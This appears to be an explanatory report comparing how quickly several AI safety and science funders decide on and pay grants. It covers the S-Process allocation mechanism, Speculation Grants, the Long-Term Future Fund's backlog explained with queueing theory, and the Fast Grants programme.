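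Muehlhauser's better argument was that he expected most new staff time to go into strategy and finding founders. That work takes months of context, and a panel reading applications doesn't attempt it. The supply of suitable people may be less of a limit than Alexander feared. Muehlhauser had hired several grantmakers for general roles straight from university or graduate school, but he could take on only so many before needing more experienced managers. Temporary evaluators would need some supervision too. So a panel could probably have shortened the queue for renewals in 2026, but it wouldn't have done much for the work Muehlhauser most wanted to expand.

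Some large renewals did go through by September. Coefficient Giving reported more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. It said staff time was still the main limit, even with the shorter process.

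### What is open in late 2026

The capacity-building programme takes applications all year, but it mostly doesn't pay for research. An academic lab could get money for a mentoring scheme or a workshop, but probably not for its experiments.

The newer option is Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, which opened in September 2026. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* also describes paid referrals for successful founders and a network of talent scouts. Initial grants are $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea over 9 to 18 months, and the largest grants can exceed $200 million. Founders whose work is going well can ask for the next stage of funding after three months, without waiting for the first grant to run out.

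In Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the project, staff say they invite promising candidates to send a proposal and may take especially strong candidates straight to a short pitch meeting. They aim for a "rapid decision" after the meeting and payment shortly afterwards, but give no number of days. Recipients outside the United States may wait longer, and funding for-profit companies also takes some extra time.

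Staff don't expect to answer every submission to Tailwind, though they had planned to reply to everyone for the governance call. They automatically discard submissions that have no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI, or that their software identifies as AI-written. Any average response time that Coefficient Giving later publishes for Tailwind will probably cover only the people it answered.

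Neither programme suits a salaried researcher who has a good experiment and needs $80,000 of computing, the kind of applicant the 2025 call was partly aimed at. For the governance call, Coefficient Giving advised past grantees to skip the form and write to the person who had handled their grant. Researchers without such a contact will mostly have to look elsewhere until another technical call opens.

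## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund combine a slow review with quick grants?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs two processes from one application form. The S-Process compares all the applicants in a round and takes four or five months to decide. Any one of about 40 people can also approve a Speculation Grant alone, sometimes within a week, and the evaluators in the next round judge how good that grant was. By the time the evaluators finished the 2025 round, the fund had already paid out about 18% of the money they recommended.

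### How the S-Process divides the money

The S in "S-process" stands for simulation. A donor, usually Jaan Tallinn, invites evaluators, called Recommenders. The fund planned to have twelve for the 2026 main round, with six general evaluators, three who had a special interest in preventing concentrations of power, and three in using AI to help people with little power. All twelve could support any application.

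For each application, an evaluator draws a curve, called a marginal value function, that shows how much good each further dollar would do. The curves slope downwards because a project usually spends its first dollars on what it needs most. In the 2021 version of the software, evaluators set three numbers for each curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and how sharply the curve bends in between. They then met several times to debate the projects that the software identified as causing the most disagreement, and could change their curves until the last meeting.

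Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators. Each curve shows how much he values each further dollar that evaluator directs, so the evaluators he trusts most control more money. In the 2021 round, the most influential evaluator directed about twice as much as the least influential.

The software then simulates the evaluators taking turns to give a small amount ($1,000 in 2021) to whichever project they value most, given what each project has already received from everyone. They can also put money into an imaginary project called "hold", which returns it to the donor for later rounds. When the budgets run out, the totals become the recommendations, which Tallinn can still adjust.

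Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, direct $50,000 each and have two applicants, a laboratory and a summer school. Ana values the laboratory's first dollar at 10, falling steadily to zero at $100,000. Ben thinks the laboratory is worthless. They agree about the school, whose first dollar they value at 6, falling to zero at $200,000. If the laboratory has received x thousand dollars and the school y thousand, the next dollar is worth:

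| | To Ana | To Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 − 0.1x | 0 |
| Summer school | 6 − 0.03y | 6 − 0.03y |

Ben puts everything into the school. Ana starts with the laboratory and never has a reason to switch. After 50 turns each, Ana values the next dollar at 5 if it goes to the laboratory and 4.5 if it goes to the school. Each project gets $50,000.

Averaging the two evaluators' opinions would make the laboratory's curve 5 − 0.05x and leave the school's at 6 − 0.03y. With $100,000 to spend, the two curves have equal values when the laboratory gets $25,000 and the school gets $75,000. The S-Process gives the laboratory twice as much because the laboratory needs only one evaluator who rates it highly.

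Tallinn's trust in each evaluator also affects the size of grants, though not always in proportion. If he gave Ben $80,000 to direct and Ana $20,000, the laboratory would get only $20,000. If he gave Ana the $80,000 instead, the laboratory would get about $54,000, because beyond that point Ana would prefer to give to the school as well.

Real rounds show the same preference for strong supporters. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, got $200,000, all of it from the evaluators interested in preventing concentrations of power. The company Ovelle Bio got $667,000 even though at least two evaluators publicly opposed the grant. The fund also adds a simulated evaluator, whose curves are the average of everybody's. This simulated evaluator directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of that round's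 $34.33 million.

Comparing all applicants at once also lets the donor see what more money would buy before deciding how much to give. That may be why the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more than its published estimate in every main round from late 2022 to 2025 (*SFF Grant & Application Announcements*; 2025 results). For 2025, it estimated $10–20 million and gave $34.92 million.

### The timetable of the 2026 round

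The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimates that a full round takes six to eight months. These were its target dates for the 2026 main round:

| Step | Date | Days after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | 22 April | 0 |
| Last day for a Speculation Grant that counts for this round | 6 May | 14 |
| Recommendations | September | 132–161 |
| Payment | Before the end of 2026 | Up to 253 |

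Publication in September is unconfirmed, but the evaluators had almost certainly finished by the start of November. By then Manifund's directory listed the fund's 2026 giving as $64 million. That is far more than the Speculation Grants alone could account for, and well above the $20–40 million the fund had estimated for all its 2026 rounds. Any delay was therefore probably a matter of weeks.

One applicant's recollection suggests that the evaluation used to be faster. Someone from Manifund said in a public discussion that the fund had taken about five months to decide on their own application, which asked for up to $1.2 million and received $90,000. They thought this was unusually slow because the fund was changing its process that year, and remembered decisions taking two or three months in earlier years. The 2026 timetable allowed four to five months from the start, so the fund now plans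 for about the same wait that this applicant considered unusual.

The wait for the next application round has also grown. The fund ran two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023, but since 2024 it has run one main round a year, plus some smaller rounds on special topics. With one main deadline a year and about five months of evaluation, the average time from idea to decision is eleven months, only one month less than at an agency with an annual call and a six-month review. Someone who had an idea on 23 April 2026, the day after the deadline, would get an answer from the S-Process 16 or 17 months later if the 2027 round follows the same calendar.

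Evaluators spend only part of those months evaluating. The fund expects about 30 hours from each of them, which would fit into a week if they had no other work. But they have other jobs, need to find times when the whole group can meet, and often want to talk to applicants. The number of applications has also grown too large for evaluators to study each one in 30 hours. An evaluator who has served in four rounds wrote that more than 200 reached them in 2026, and that every evaluator had to at least skim all of them. Thirty hours allows about nine minutes for each application, or about two hours if the twelve evaluators divide the work. This evaluator had worked more than 30 hours in every round, sometimes several times more, still felt short of time, and thought the process was breaking down under the number of applications.

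### A grant first and the evaluation afterwards

Speculation Grants are for projects that can't wait for the slow review. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the Speculators, who approve these grants. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, which the fund last updated in February 2025, puts their number at about 40 and their combined budget at about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Each Speculator can approve a grant alone, although the fund expects them to tell the others.

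Approval can come as little as a week after the application, but the fund doesn't promise a date. A decision can also come two weeks after the next round's deadline, or later if there is a practical problem. Most organisations get the money within a month of approval. In the best case, an applicant could therefore go from application to payment in about five weeks, compared with the 142 days that a US nonprofit could expect under Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. An applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether approval is delayed or the application has been rejected.

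Applicants fill out the same form for quick and slow grants. The fund tells them, "To get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less." Open Philanthropy's call started with 300 words because staff would read the full proposal before paying anything. A Speculator pays first, and the evaluators of the next round still need the full application to judge the grant. The applicant therefore has to write everything at the start, but never has to write a second document.

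When the next round ends, the fund deducts the quick grant from the round's recommendation. If the quick grant was Y and the evaluators recommend a total of Z, the organisation gets a further

max(0, Z − Y)

which means Z − Y if that is positive and nothing otherwise. In all, it gets Y or Z, whichever is larger. Four organisations in the 2025 round show the possible outcomes.

| Organisation | Speculation Grant | Evaluators' recommendation | Further money | Total |
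|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | $10,000 | $336,000 | $326,000 | $336,000 |
| Encode AI | $234,000 | $516,000 | $282,000 | $516,000 |
| Open Memetics Institute | $100,000 | $100,000 | None | $100,000 |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | None | $520,000 |

Taking quick money therefore never reduces the total. The applicant risks only its reputation, because a poor result in the round reflects badly on it and on the Speculator who approved the grant.

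The fund explains what happens to the Speculator using a fictional one, Alice, who has a budget of $200,000. The budget is a spreadsheet entry recording how much the fund plans to give on Alice's advice, and Alice receives none of it. When Alice approves $50,000 for the fictional Beta Institute, $150,000 remains.

In the next round, the evaluators' curves for the Beta Institute put a value on that $50,000. The software counts the best dollar in the whole round as worth $1 and every other dollar as worth less, and in the example the $50,000 comes out at $33,000. Tallinn then decides how much to put back into all the Speculators' budgets together, and the software divides it in proportion to these values. If he chooses three times the combined value of the grants, Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and the new budget is

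$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

Alice's budget grew partly because the grant was fairly good and partly because Tallinn chose to expand the programme. If he had put back only the combined value, Alice would have $183,000, less than at the start. A multiplier of about 1.5 would have left the budget unchanged. If Alice is also an evaluator in the round, the software leaves out Alice's curves when it values the grant.

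This rule lets the fund check quick decisions without slowing them down. Speculators will have less to give if they repeatedly back projects that later evaluators rate poorly, and more if they show good judgement. They can still back a project that they expect the evaluators to undervalue, but doing so reduces their future budget. However, the rule measures whether the next group of evaluators agrees with a grant, not whether the project worked. The evaluators may judge a grant only a few months after the money arrived, before most research has produced anything.

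Speculators' budgets also reset only when a round ends, so the quick grants still depend on the slow review's schedule. If a Speculator approved a grant on 7 May 2026, the day after the cut-off, the fund would count it in the next round, probably in 2027, and the Speculator would have that much less to give until then. Speculators also have a reason to wait until a round's deadline, when they can see everybody who has applied. The fund tells applicants that applying early improves their chances, but Speculators may still be slow to decide on an application made in June.

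### Who gets the quick money

Speculators also act as a filter, because an application needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of a place in the round. More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had one. Evaluators added most of the others by hand.

The 2025 results suggest that many Speculation Grants served mainly to get applicants into the slower review. Of the fund's 88 published recommendations, 82 went to applicants who already had a Speculation Grant. The median Speculation Grant among those 82 was $40,000. PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships on AI safety, had $20,000 before the evaluators recommended just over $1 million, most of it on condition that it raised matching donations. For an organisation of that size, $20,000 doesn't cover much of its costs during the review.

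A smaller group of applicants got quick grants large enough to sustain a project. RAND's centre for technology and security policy received $490,000 and the Center for AI Safety about $434,000. The quick route seems to work best for organisations that Speculators already know well enough to risk most of a typical budget on. The fund can pay independent researchers only through a fiscal sponsor, and they must have an agreement with one before they apply, so the process takes longer for those who still need to arrange it.

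In 2025, seven organisations had received more in Speculation Grants than the evaluators later recommended, by $0.59 million in total. As a rough measure of how much the fund overpaid through haste, that is about 9% of the $6.74 million in quick money it had paid to organisations on the list. The real figure is probably higher. The seven organisations account for the whole $0.59 million, so either every applicant with a Speculation Grant got something from the round, or the total leaves out those that got nothing. The total more likely leaves them out, because the round was competitive.

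### Lightspeed Grants and what it cost

In 2023 Oliver Habryka, who had designed the Speculation Grants system with Andrew Critch, tried to speed up the main round as well. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit he runs and the one behind the discussion site LessWrong, started a programme called Lightspeed Grants. Applications were open for 30 days, until 6 July. The form was supposed to take an hour or two, and Lightcone promised an answer within 60 days, around the start of August. Applicants who explained why they needed money urgently could opt into a 14-day track, where the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators could approve grants from their existing budgets.

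Habryka later recalled that everyone who had asked for a quick grant got an answer within two weeks, and that the main decisions came on the promised date or perhaps a week or two later. Another person in the same discussion remembered the decisions taking much longer than expected, but thought the organisers had kept applicants well informed. Even if Habryka's account is too generous, the round used the same kind of evaluation as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and was much faster than the four or five months the fund now plans for.

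That person also thought the S-Process was a strange choice for a programme meant to be fast, because no grants can go out until every part is ready, so a small problem can delay everyone. Habryka replied that the quick grants were by far the fastest way of making decisions that he knew of. This is true of the 14-day track, but the objection was about the main round. Evaluators can't take turns giving money until they have all finished their curves, so an applicant who needs the main round depends on the slowest evaluator. The 14-day track reduced this problem by letting urgent applicants avoid the main round.

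Lightspeed Grants announced a budget of $5 million and gave $9.62 million, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund included in its own total for late 2023. Lightspeed then stopped making grants. The round had paid five evaluators $20,000 each and taken about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, much of it Habryka's. He estimated that running it again would cost about $500,000 a year, or about 5% of what the round had given away. Donors who were willing to fund grants were less interested in funding the organisation that made them. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy was willing to support only Lightcone's work on LessWrong. FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, was also suing Lightcone at the time.

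### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's next attempt, Lightcone Commons, charges donors for the work. According to its *The commons without the tragedy*, donors pay 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators. Habryka expected the first round to give away $15–25 million. At the full rate, the platform would receive $450,000–750,000 of that round's fees, so one round could bring in about as much as he had thought a year of Lightspeed Grants would cost. The largest donors pay a lower rate. Tallinn and Moskovitz both joined the first round, as did the Long-Term Future Fund, which put in about $2 million as it wound down.

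Lightcone Commons keeps the S-Process's basic method but drops some of the rules that made it slow. Evaluators don't have to look at every application and can keep to the subjects they know. Quick grants no longer determine which applications enter the round. The form has four required sections, and applicants can edit their answers after submitting it, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. The platform also funds individuals and provides fiscal sponsorship if their work counts as charitable, so they don't have to find a sponsor first.

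The rule for quick grants, which the platform calls direct grants, is simpler too. If Alice gave the Beta Institute $50,000 under this system and the next round allocated it at least that much, she would get exactly $50,000 back, restoring her budget to $200,000. If the round gave the institute nothing, she would normally get nothing back. Donors can top up the budgets of people whose grants turned out well, or partly refund a grant that nearly made the cut. Habryka limited direct grants to a small number in the first round. In later rounds, he wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within a week or two.

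The first round closed on 22 August 2026, and Habryka promised recommendations by about 22 October. The platform had published nothing by 1 November, but by 14 November it had announced that the grants were decided and published a report on them. The public results were therefore between 10 and 23 days late, although some applicants, such as Manifold Markets, heard earlier. The table compares the three programmes' times, counted from the application deadline.

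| Round | Promised time to decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | 132–161 days | Probably decided by 1 November, 193 days after the deadline |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | About 26 days | On time or one to two weeks late, according to Habryka |
| Lightcone Commons, first round, 2026 | 61 days | Results published after 71–84 days |

All three use the S-Process, so the method itself doesn't need five months. Lightcone Commons was late but still took about half as long as the Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to take. The differences probably come from how many applications each evaluator reviews, how many meetings each attends, and how soon the organisers set the final date.

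Donors on the platform must send the money within two months of locking in their grants, and Lightcone Commons bars anyone who fails to do so from all future rounds. Applicants should normally have the money within a month of the decision, though it can take longer outside the United States.

With a round every three months and two months of evaluation, an applicant waits three and a half months on average from submission to decision. The wait ranges from two months for those who apply just before a deadline to five for those who just miss one. The platform's newer plan for monthly rounds would cut the average to two and a half months if evaluation still took two months, but rounds would then overlap. Habryka told evaluators to expect at least 40–50 hours of work at the start and another 20–30 hours per quarterly round. Each monthly round would bring fewer new applications, but evaluators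 would have to revise their rankings three times as often.

The 2% fee may persuade evaluators to do it. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000, the same as the flat payment from Lightspeed Grants, and one who directs $3 million earns $60,000. But they earn nothing when they advise a donor to keep the money for a later round.

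## Why did the Long-Term Future Fund slow down as applications grew?

The Long-Term Future Fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. Its reviewers, most of whom had other jobs, went from making 34 grants a year to 263. Half of applicants still got an answer within about a month, but some waited far longer, and the fund missed both applicants' deadlines and its own. The most likely explanation is that a small team was working close to its limit, where a few extra applications a month can add weeks to the average wait.

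### From three deadlines a year to none

Until 2021 the fund held three grant rounds a year. Early that year, EA Funds published dates for six rounds, with each decision planned for 26 days after the deadline. Deadlines were about four months apart, so someone with a new idea waited two months on average for the next one and about 87 days in total for a decision, although the fund offered to answer urgent applications sooner.

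The fund was already getting more applications by early 2021. It received 129 for its March deadline, compared with 91 in a similar round in April 2019 (Bergal 2021, *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*). The median request doubled from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Asya Bergal, who had become the fund's chair that February, thought the fund was mostly getting more applications rather than better ones.

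Later in 2021 the fund dropped its deadlines and began accepting applications at any time, a change Bergal had pushed for. It aimed to evaluate most applications within 21 days and all within 42. Successful applicants would then wait one to six weeks for payment, because EA Funds paid grants in monthly batches. Two years later Bergal still thought the change was right, because the fund saw good projects that funders with fixed dates or narrower interests missed.

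### How long applicants waited

Monthly applications roughly doubled between 2020 and late 2021, and doubled again in 2022. *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the monthly rates up to early 2023 and the first response time in the table. The rate for the following year comes from *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), which reports 825 applications in 11 months.

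| Period | Applications per month | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | Not published |
| July to December 2021 | 35 | Not published |
| 2022 | 69 | Median 29 days (January 2022 to April 2023) |
| Early 2023 | 90 | Included in the figure above |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 75 | Median about a month, mean about two months (September 2023) |

The September 2023 figures come from a fund manager, Linchuan Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. Zhang was recalling them from the last time the fund had checked, and called them "obviously very bad". Bergal had earlier given a mean of 54 days across the fund's whole history, but warned that this number was unstable.

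Even a two-month mean wait was shorter than the 87 days that the old calendar implied for someone with a new idea, so by that measure applicants were better off on average under the rolling system than under the old rounds. But with the rounds, they knew when they would get an answer. In September 2023 the fund's website still listed a response time of up to eight weeks, and typically four, so many applicants must have waited longer than that maximum. A commenter in the question session complained about this and said that even weeks after the fund's own deadline, applicants could need several emails to find out what was happening. Zhang apologised and said the website was out of date.

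Another applicant reported waiting four months and getting no answer to emails, and knew a couple of people with the same problem. These accounts show how long the worst waits were, but not how common they were. Applicants who filled in EA Funds' anonymous feedback form were more positive, rating processing time 4.58 out of 5 on average, although the manager who quoted the score didn't know what share of applicants had responded.

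The same manager published newer response times for all of EA Funds combined. For applications from the previous 90 days, the mean was 25 days and the median 20. These figures are much better than the earlier ones, partly because they include only recent applications. Nobody who applied in those 90 days can have waited longer than 90 days, so the calculation leaves out the longest waits, which pulled the earlier mean far above the median.

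The fund's managers also objected to being compared with an ideal funder. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Someone who had raised money for ordinary charities guessed that 80% of institutional funders take longer than two months to answer. Both points are reasonable, but they don't address the complaint that the fund gave applicants dates it couldn't keep.

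### The chair's explanation

When Bergal announced in 2023 that she was stepping down as chair, she accepted a good share of the blame for the slowdown. Most fund managers worked 3–10 hours a week on the fund, alongside jobs they often considered more important. Parikh was the only full-time employee across all of EA Funds. The part-timers had no manager in the ordinary sense, so the fund couldn't count on them to work particular hours, and several left to concentrate on their main jobs.

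Rolling applications made it harder for fund managers to keep up. Under the old system, a manager with a demanding job could set aside a few weeks three times a year. After the change, each application had its own deadline, so managers had to work on applications every week.

The chair's job had also grown. It once involved little more than assigning applications, but by 2023 Bergal, the chair, was tracking deadlines and checking the decisions on most applications as well, because only one manager had looked at each of them. Bergal spent less time on applications evaluated by more experienced managers, so the chair's workload rose whenever a new manager replaced one who had left.

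FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending a major source of money for the kinds of projects the Long-Term Future Fund supports. More people then applied to the fund, and each decision was harder because less money was available. Dealing with the aftermath also overwhelmed one fund manager.

Habryka, one of the managers, estimated in the September 2023 discussion that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. At 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, that is 3,000 hours a year. The fund received about 830 applications in 2022, so the managers had roughly three and a half hours for each one, including references, emails and the chair's check.

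### A queue near its limit

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps explain why growth of this kind can cause sudden delays. In the simplest model, one reviewer takes applications in the order they arrive. The gaps between arrivals and the time needed for each application both vary at random. If the reviewer can finish μ applications a month on average, and λ arrive, the average time from application to decision is

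1/(μ − λ)

months. The table uses a capacity of 80 applications a month, which is an illustrative number, since the fund never published its capacity.

| Applications arriving per month | Average time to decision | Average number in progress or waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Less than a day | 1 |
| 70 | 3 days | 7 |
| 75 | 6 days | 15 |
| 79 | 1 month | 79 |
| 79.5 | 2 months | 159 |

A 14% increase in applications, from 70 a month to 79.5, makes the average wait twenty times as long. This happens because a reviewer's unused hours in a quiet week are lost, while the extra work from a busy week carries over. A reviewer with plenty of slack clears that work within days, but one with almost no slack may need many months to recover from one busy month.

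If applications keep arriving faster than the reviewer can finish them, the backlog keeps growing and the formula no longer applies. A reviewer who can finish 80 applications a month would have a backlog of 40, about two weeks' work, after four months at the early 2023 rate of 90. When arrivals then fell to 75 a month, the reviewer would reduce the backlog by only five a month and would need eight months to clear it. Someone who applied in autumn 2023 would still be waiting behind the backlog from spring.

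The FTX collapse could have both increased applications and reduced the fund's capacity to evaluate them. At the 2022 average of 69 applications a month, if harder decisions and a missing colleague cut capacity from 80 a month to 70, the average wait in the formula would rise from about three days to a month, even with no increase in applications.

A related result, Little's law, allows a check on the fund's own numbers. In any queue that is neither growing nor shrinking, the average number of applications equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. The manager who published the newer response times said the Long-Term Future Fund had more than 100 applications in its pipeline. If about 75 arrived each month, the average application spent at least 100 ÷ 75 months there, or about 40 days. That is well above the 25-day mean in the same comment, which supports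 the suspicion that the 90-day figures were too low. It is also below the two months that Zhang gave, so the fund may have improved somewhat.

### What the formula leaves out

The fund's median wait was 29 days when the formula, with a capacity of 80, would mostly give a few days. Even with no queue, a manager who works five hours a week and needs three and a half hours for an application will take most of a week over it, and referees and applicants need time to answer emails. A more realistic model would add perhaps two or three weeks to every wait, whatever the number of applications.

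Each application also went through several steps. After one manager evaluated it, others voted, the chair reviewed the evaluation, outside advisers could comment, and the chair gave the decision, which was still subject to legal review. The slowest step limits the whole process. If the managers could evaluate 100 applications a month but the chair could check only 80, hiring another manager wouldn't have shortened the queue. It might have lengthened it for a while, because new managers took up more of the chair's time.

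Some applications were also waiting for money. By mid-2023 the fund was spending about $1 million a month and had just under $1 million in reserve. It put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that were good enough to fund, and tried to refer some of them to other funders. Zhang said both practices added delay, as did the time managers now spent on fundraising. Another manager thought the team was taking longer to decide on each grant because the borderline ones were now better. The fund's acceptance rate fell from 37.4% in the period to April 2023 (*April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) to 19.3% over the following 11 months.

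The formula also assumes that reviewers take applications in order. Bergal was encouraging the managers to begin with those that looked most promising at a glance. This makes sense when time is short, and it gets the best projects their money sooner, but the others are pushed back each time a better one arrives. The typical wait can stay at one month while some borderline applicants wait four.

The commenter who had complained about the website suggested automatic deadline reminders. The fund already had them, and Zhang thought that ignoring one deadline made it easier for managers to ignore the next. Reminders can change which application a manager reads first, but not how much time the manager has. The fund could only have fixed the problem by finding more reviewing time, spending less time on each application, or receiving fewer applications.

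### Back to rounds

Bergal had suggested more managers, a full-time chair or a return to rounds. The fund struggled to hire. People who knew technical AI safety were especially hard to recruit because they usually preferred to do the research themselves. Someone who replied to the complaint about the website thought the fund should go back to rounds if it couldn't hire full-time staff within a few months.

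In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it would try a fixed application deadline. It promised everyone who applied by 15 February 2025 an answer by 31 March and said that most successful applicants would have their money by 30 April. This allowed 44 days for decisions, compared with 26 under the old calendar and a median of about a month under rolling applications. The fund hoped to make its response times predictable and to compare applicants at a time when it did not have enough money for all the good projects. Urgent applicants could use a fast track but would face a much higher bar.

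The fund planned to answer everyone already in its pipeline by 1 February, but it would answer most of the promising applications with an invitation to join the new round. Someone who had applied in early December and joined the round could therefore wait almost four months for a decision. The fund doesn't seem to have published whether it met its dates, so the trial offers little evidence on whether rounds work better.

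EA Funds began a two-month pause in June 2025, a month after the round's payments were due to finish, while it left its legal host and merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). EA Funds staff said managers would keep evaluating applications, but nobody would carry out due diligence or send payments. Successful applicants had to complete their paperwork by 10 June or wait until August. Faster reviewing could not have got money to anyone sooner during those two months.

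### Why the fund closed

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh, by then the fund's chair, gave the reasons for its closure in August 2026. The managers had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons, and other funders had begun making many of the kinds of grants that had been rare when the fund started in 2017. Parikh did not list response times among the reasons.

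Legal friction also slowed the fund. Some of the grants Parikh was most excited about went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy. These created more legal risk for CEA, and Parikh had begun to avoid considering grants that CEA would find hard to handle. Parikh thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for CEA but didn't want to keep making it.

The fund also relied on part-timers partly by choice. Parikh thought that people who make grants full-time lose touch with the work they fund, so the fund used managers who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. Parikh also doubted that evaluators' hours were the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, and thought it mattered more that the field notice important ideas that others overlooked. That may be true of the field as a whole, but this fund was plainly short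 of evaluators' hours, in large part because it chose part-time experts.

About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept control of about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and planned to distribute most of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which waived its fees on the money. The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. The managers copied nearly all the applications they had permission to share into Lightcone Commons, so those applicants didn't have to reapply, and promised everyone still waiting an answer.

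### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. EA Funds chose full-time staff partly because its Animal Welfare Fund had grown quickly after hiring a full-time leader. When the new fund opened, it was also hiring a program officer who would spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. The fund's grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It accepts applications at any time from individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects.

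Two full-time staff may not have many more hours for applications than the old fund's managers had between them, particularly since Lundin also has to raise money and write public reports. They can work on applications every week without fitting them around another job, though, and they don't need a busy chair to check every decision made by somebody who reviews a few applications a month. This should reduce the delays between steps, but the new fund would still fall behind if it received 75–90 applications a month and spent more time on each than the old fund did.

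Money may run short before staff time does. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants from May 2023 to March 2024 averaged about $38,000. At that size, the seed grant would pay for about 24 grants, as many as the old fund made in less than two months. The Transformative AI Fund hopes to raise several times as much. If it doesn't raise that much, good applications could wait for donations, as they did in 2023.

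The fund gave no response time at its launch. By November it was stating six to eight weeks, at least twice the 21 days that its predecessor aimed for in 2021. The longer estimate may still be more useful to applicants, who can plan around eight weeks if the fund keeps to it. Donors also have little information about the new fund so far. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, says on its *Effective Altruism Funds* page that it hasn't evaluated the new fund and that its positive view of the old one doesn't carry over.

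EA Funds said that donors and applicants should judge the fund by its quarterly reports, and promised the first one, with response times, before the end of 2026. It had not appeared by early December. The commenter who criticised the old fund's statistics had already said that such a report should cover only applications at least three months old, so that long waits have time to show up, and state how many of them are still unanswered. The commenter also wanted it to give the time within which the fund answered 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of applicants, and to explain whether these figures include the applications it rejected at a glance.

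## What did the COVID-era Fast Grants programme achieve, and what does its evidence show?

In April 2020 Fast Grants, a private programme for COVID-19 research, received 4,000 applications in a week and awarded about $21 million within days. Its founders think it brought some important work forward by perhaps six months, but nobody outside the programme seems to have tested this. Several AI safety funders now work at a similar speed, though under different conditions.

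### A half-hour form

The idea for Fast Grants came out of a five-minute call in March 2020 between Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe (Stiffman, 2023, *Quick grants from tech billionaires aim to speed up science research*). At the time, virologists were waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants to the new virus. Cowen, Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu launched the programme about ten days after they had the idea. They later described it in Future (2021), a magazine published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

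The founders could start that quickly partly because Cowen already ran Emergent Ventures, a quick grant programme at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Mercatus handled the money for a fee of less than 3%. In 2020 the founders raised more than $50 million, mostly from technology billionaires, and several donors gave seven-figure sums without speaking to them.

Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* sets out the rules. Applicants had to be principal investigators (scientists who run their own laboratory or research programme) at an academic institution in any country. They also had to need more money to finish a project that was already under way and could help against COVID-19 within six months. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000. The form was supposed to take less than 30 minutes, and the founders promised an answer within 48 hours.

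The organisers of Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications and closed the call after receiving 4,000. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reports that 127 applicants, about 3%, shared $21 million, an average of $165,000 each. By the end of 2020 the programme had received more than 6,000 applications and made over 260 grants.

Twenty scientists, mostly early in their careers and from leading universities, reviewed the applications. Each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on the whole programme, for a total of 400 to 800 hours. If they had split the applications evenly and read each one once, they would have had four to eight minutes per application, compared with about three and a half hours for the Long-Term Future Fund's managers. At least three reviewers read every application that won money, but they didn't have to agree. The founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers strongly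 wanted to fund, much as the S-Process favours projects with one strong supporter.

Winners could choose whether the money went to them or to their university, which could take at most 10% for overhead. They had to send a one-paragraph update each month for six months and post their papers publicly as preprints. The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*, a page from one of the donors, says payment usually took as long as the university needed to process it, typically under a week. Some universities sped up too; Loma Linda University's grants office, for example, set up a special submission procedure for the programme, according to the university's *$10 Million for COVID-19 Research* (2020).

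*A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) gives the dates of one grant. Jonathan Maguire, a paediatrician at the University of Toronto, applied on 6 April 2020, got approval on 16 April and received the money on 20 April. The decision took ten days instead of the promised 48 hours. This may be because 48-hour decisions started only on 12 April, according to Loma Linda's notice, or because Thistledown, the Canadian foundation that paid for the Canadian grants, needed time to approve them. The application date may also be slightly wrong, since it is a day before the official launch. Even so, Maguire had the money in two weeks, while the median grantee of the EA Infrastructure Fund waited 57 days.

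The founders slowed down for the second call, which opened on 12 July with a 14-day limit. They explained that many of the obvious projects were already under way and that a closer look at each proposal was worth the extra time.

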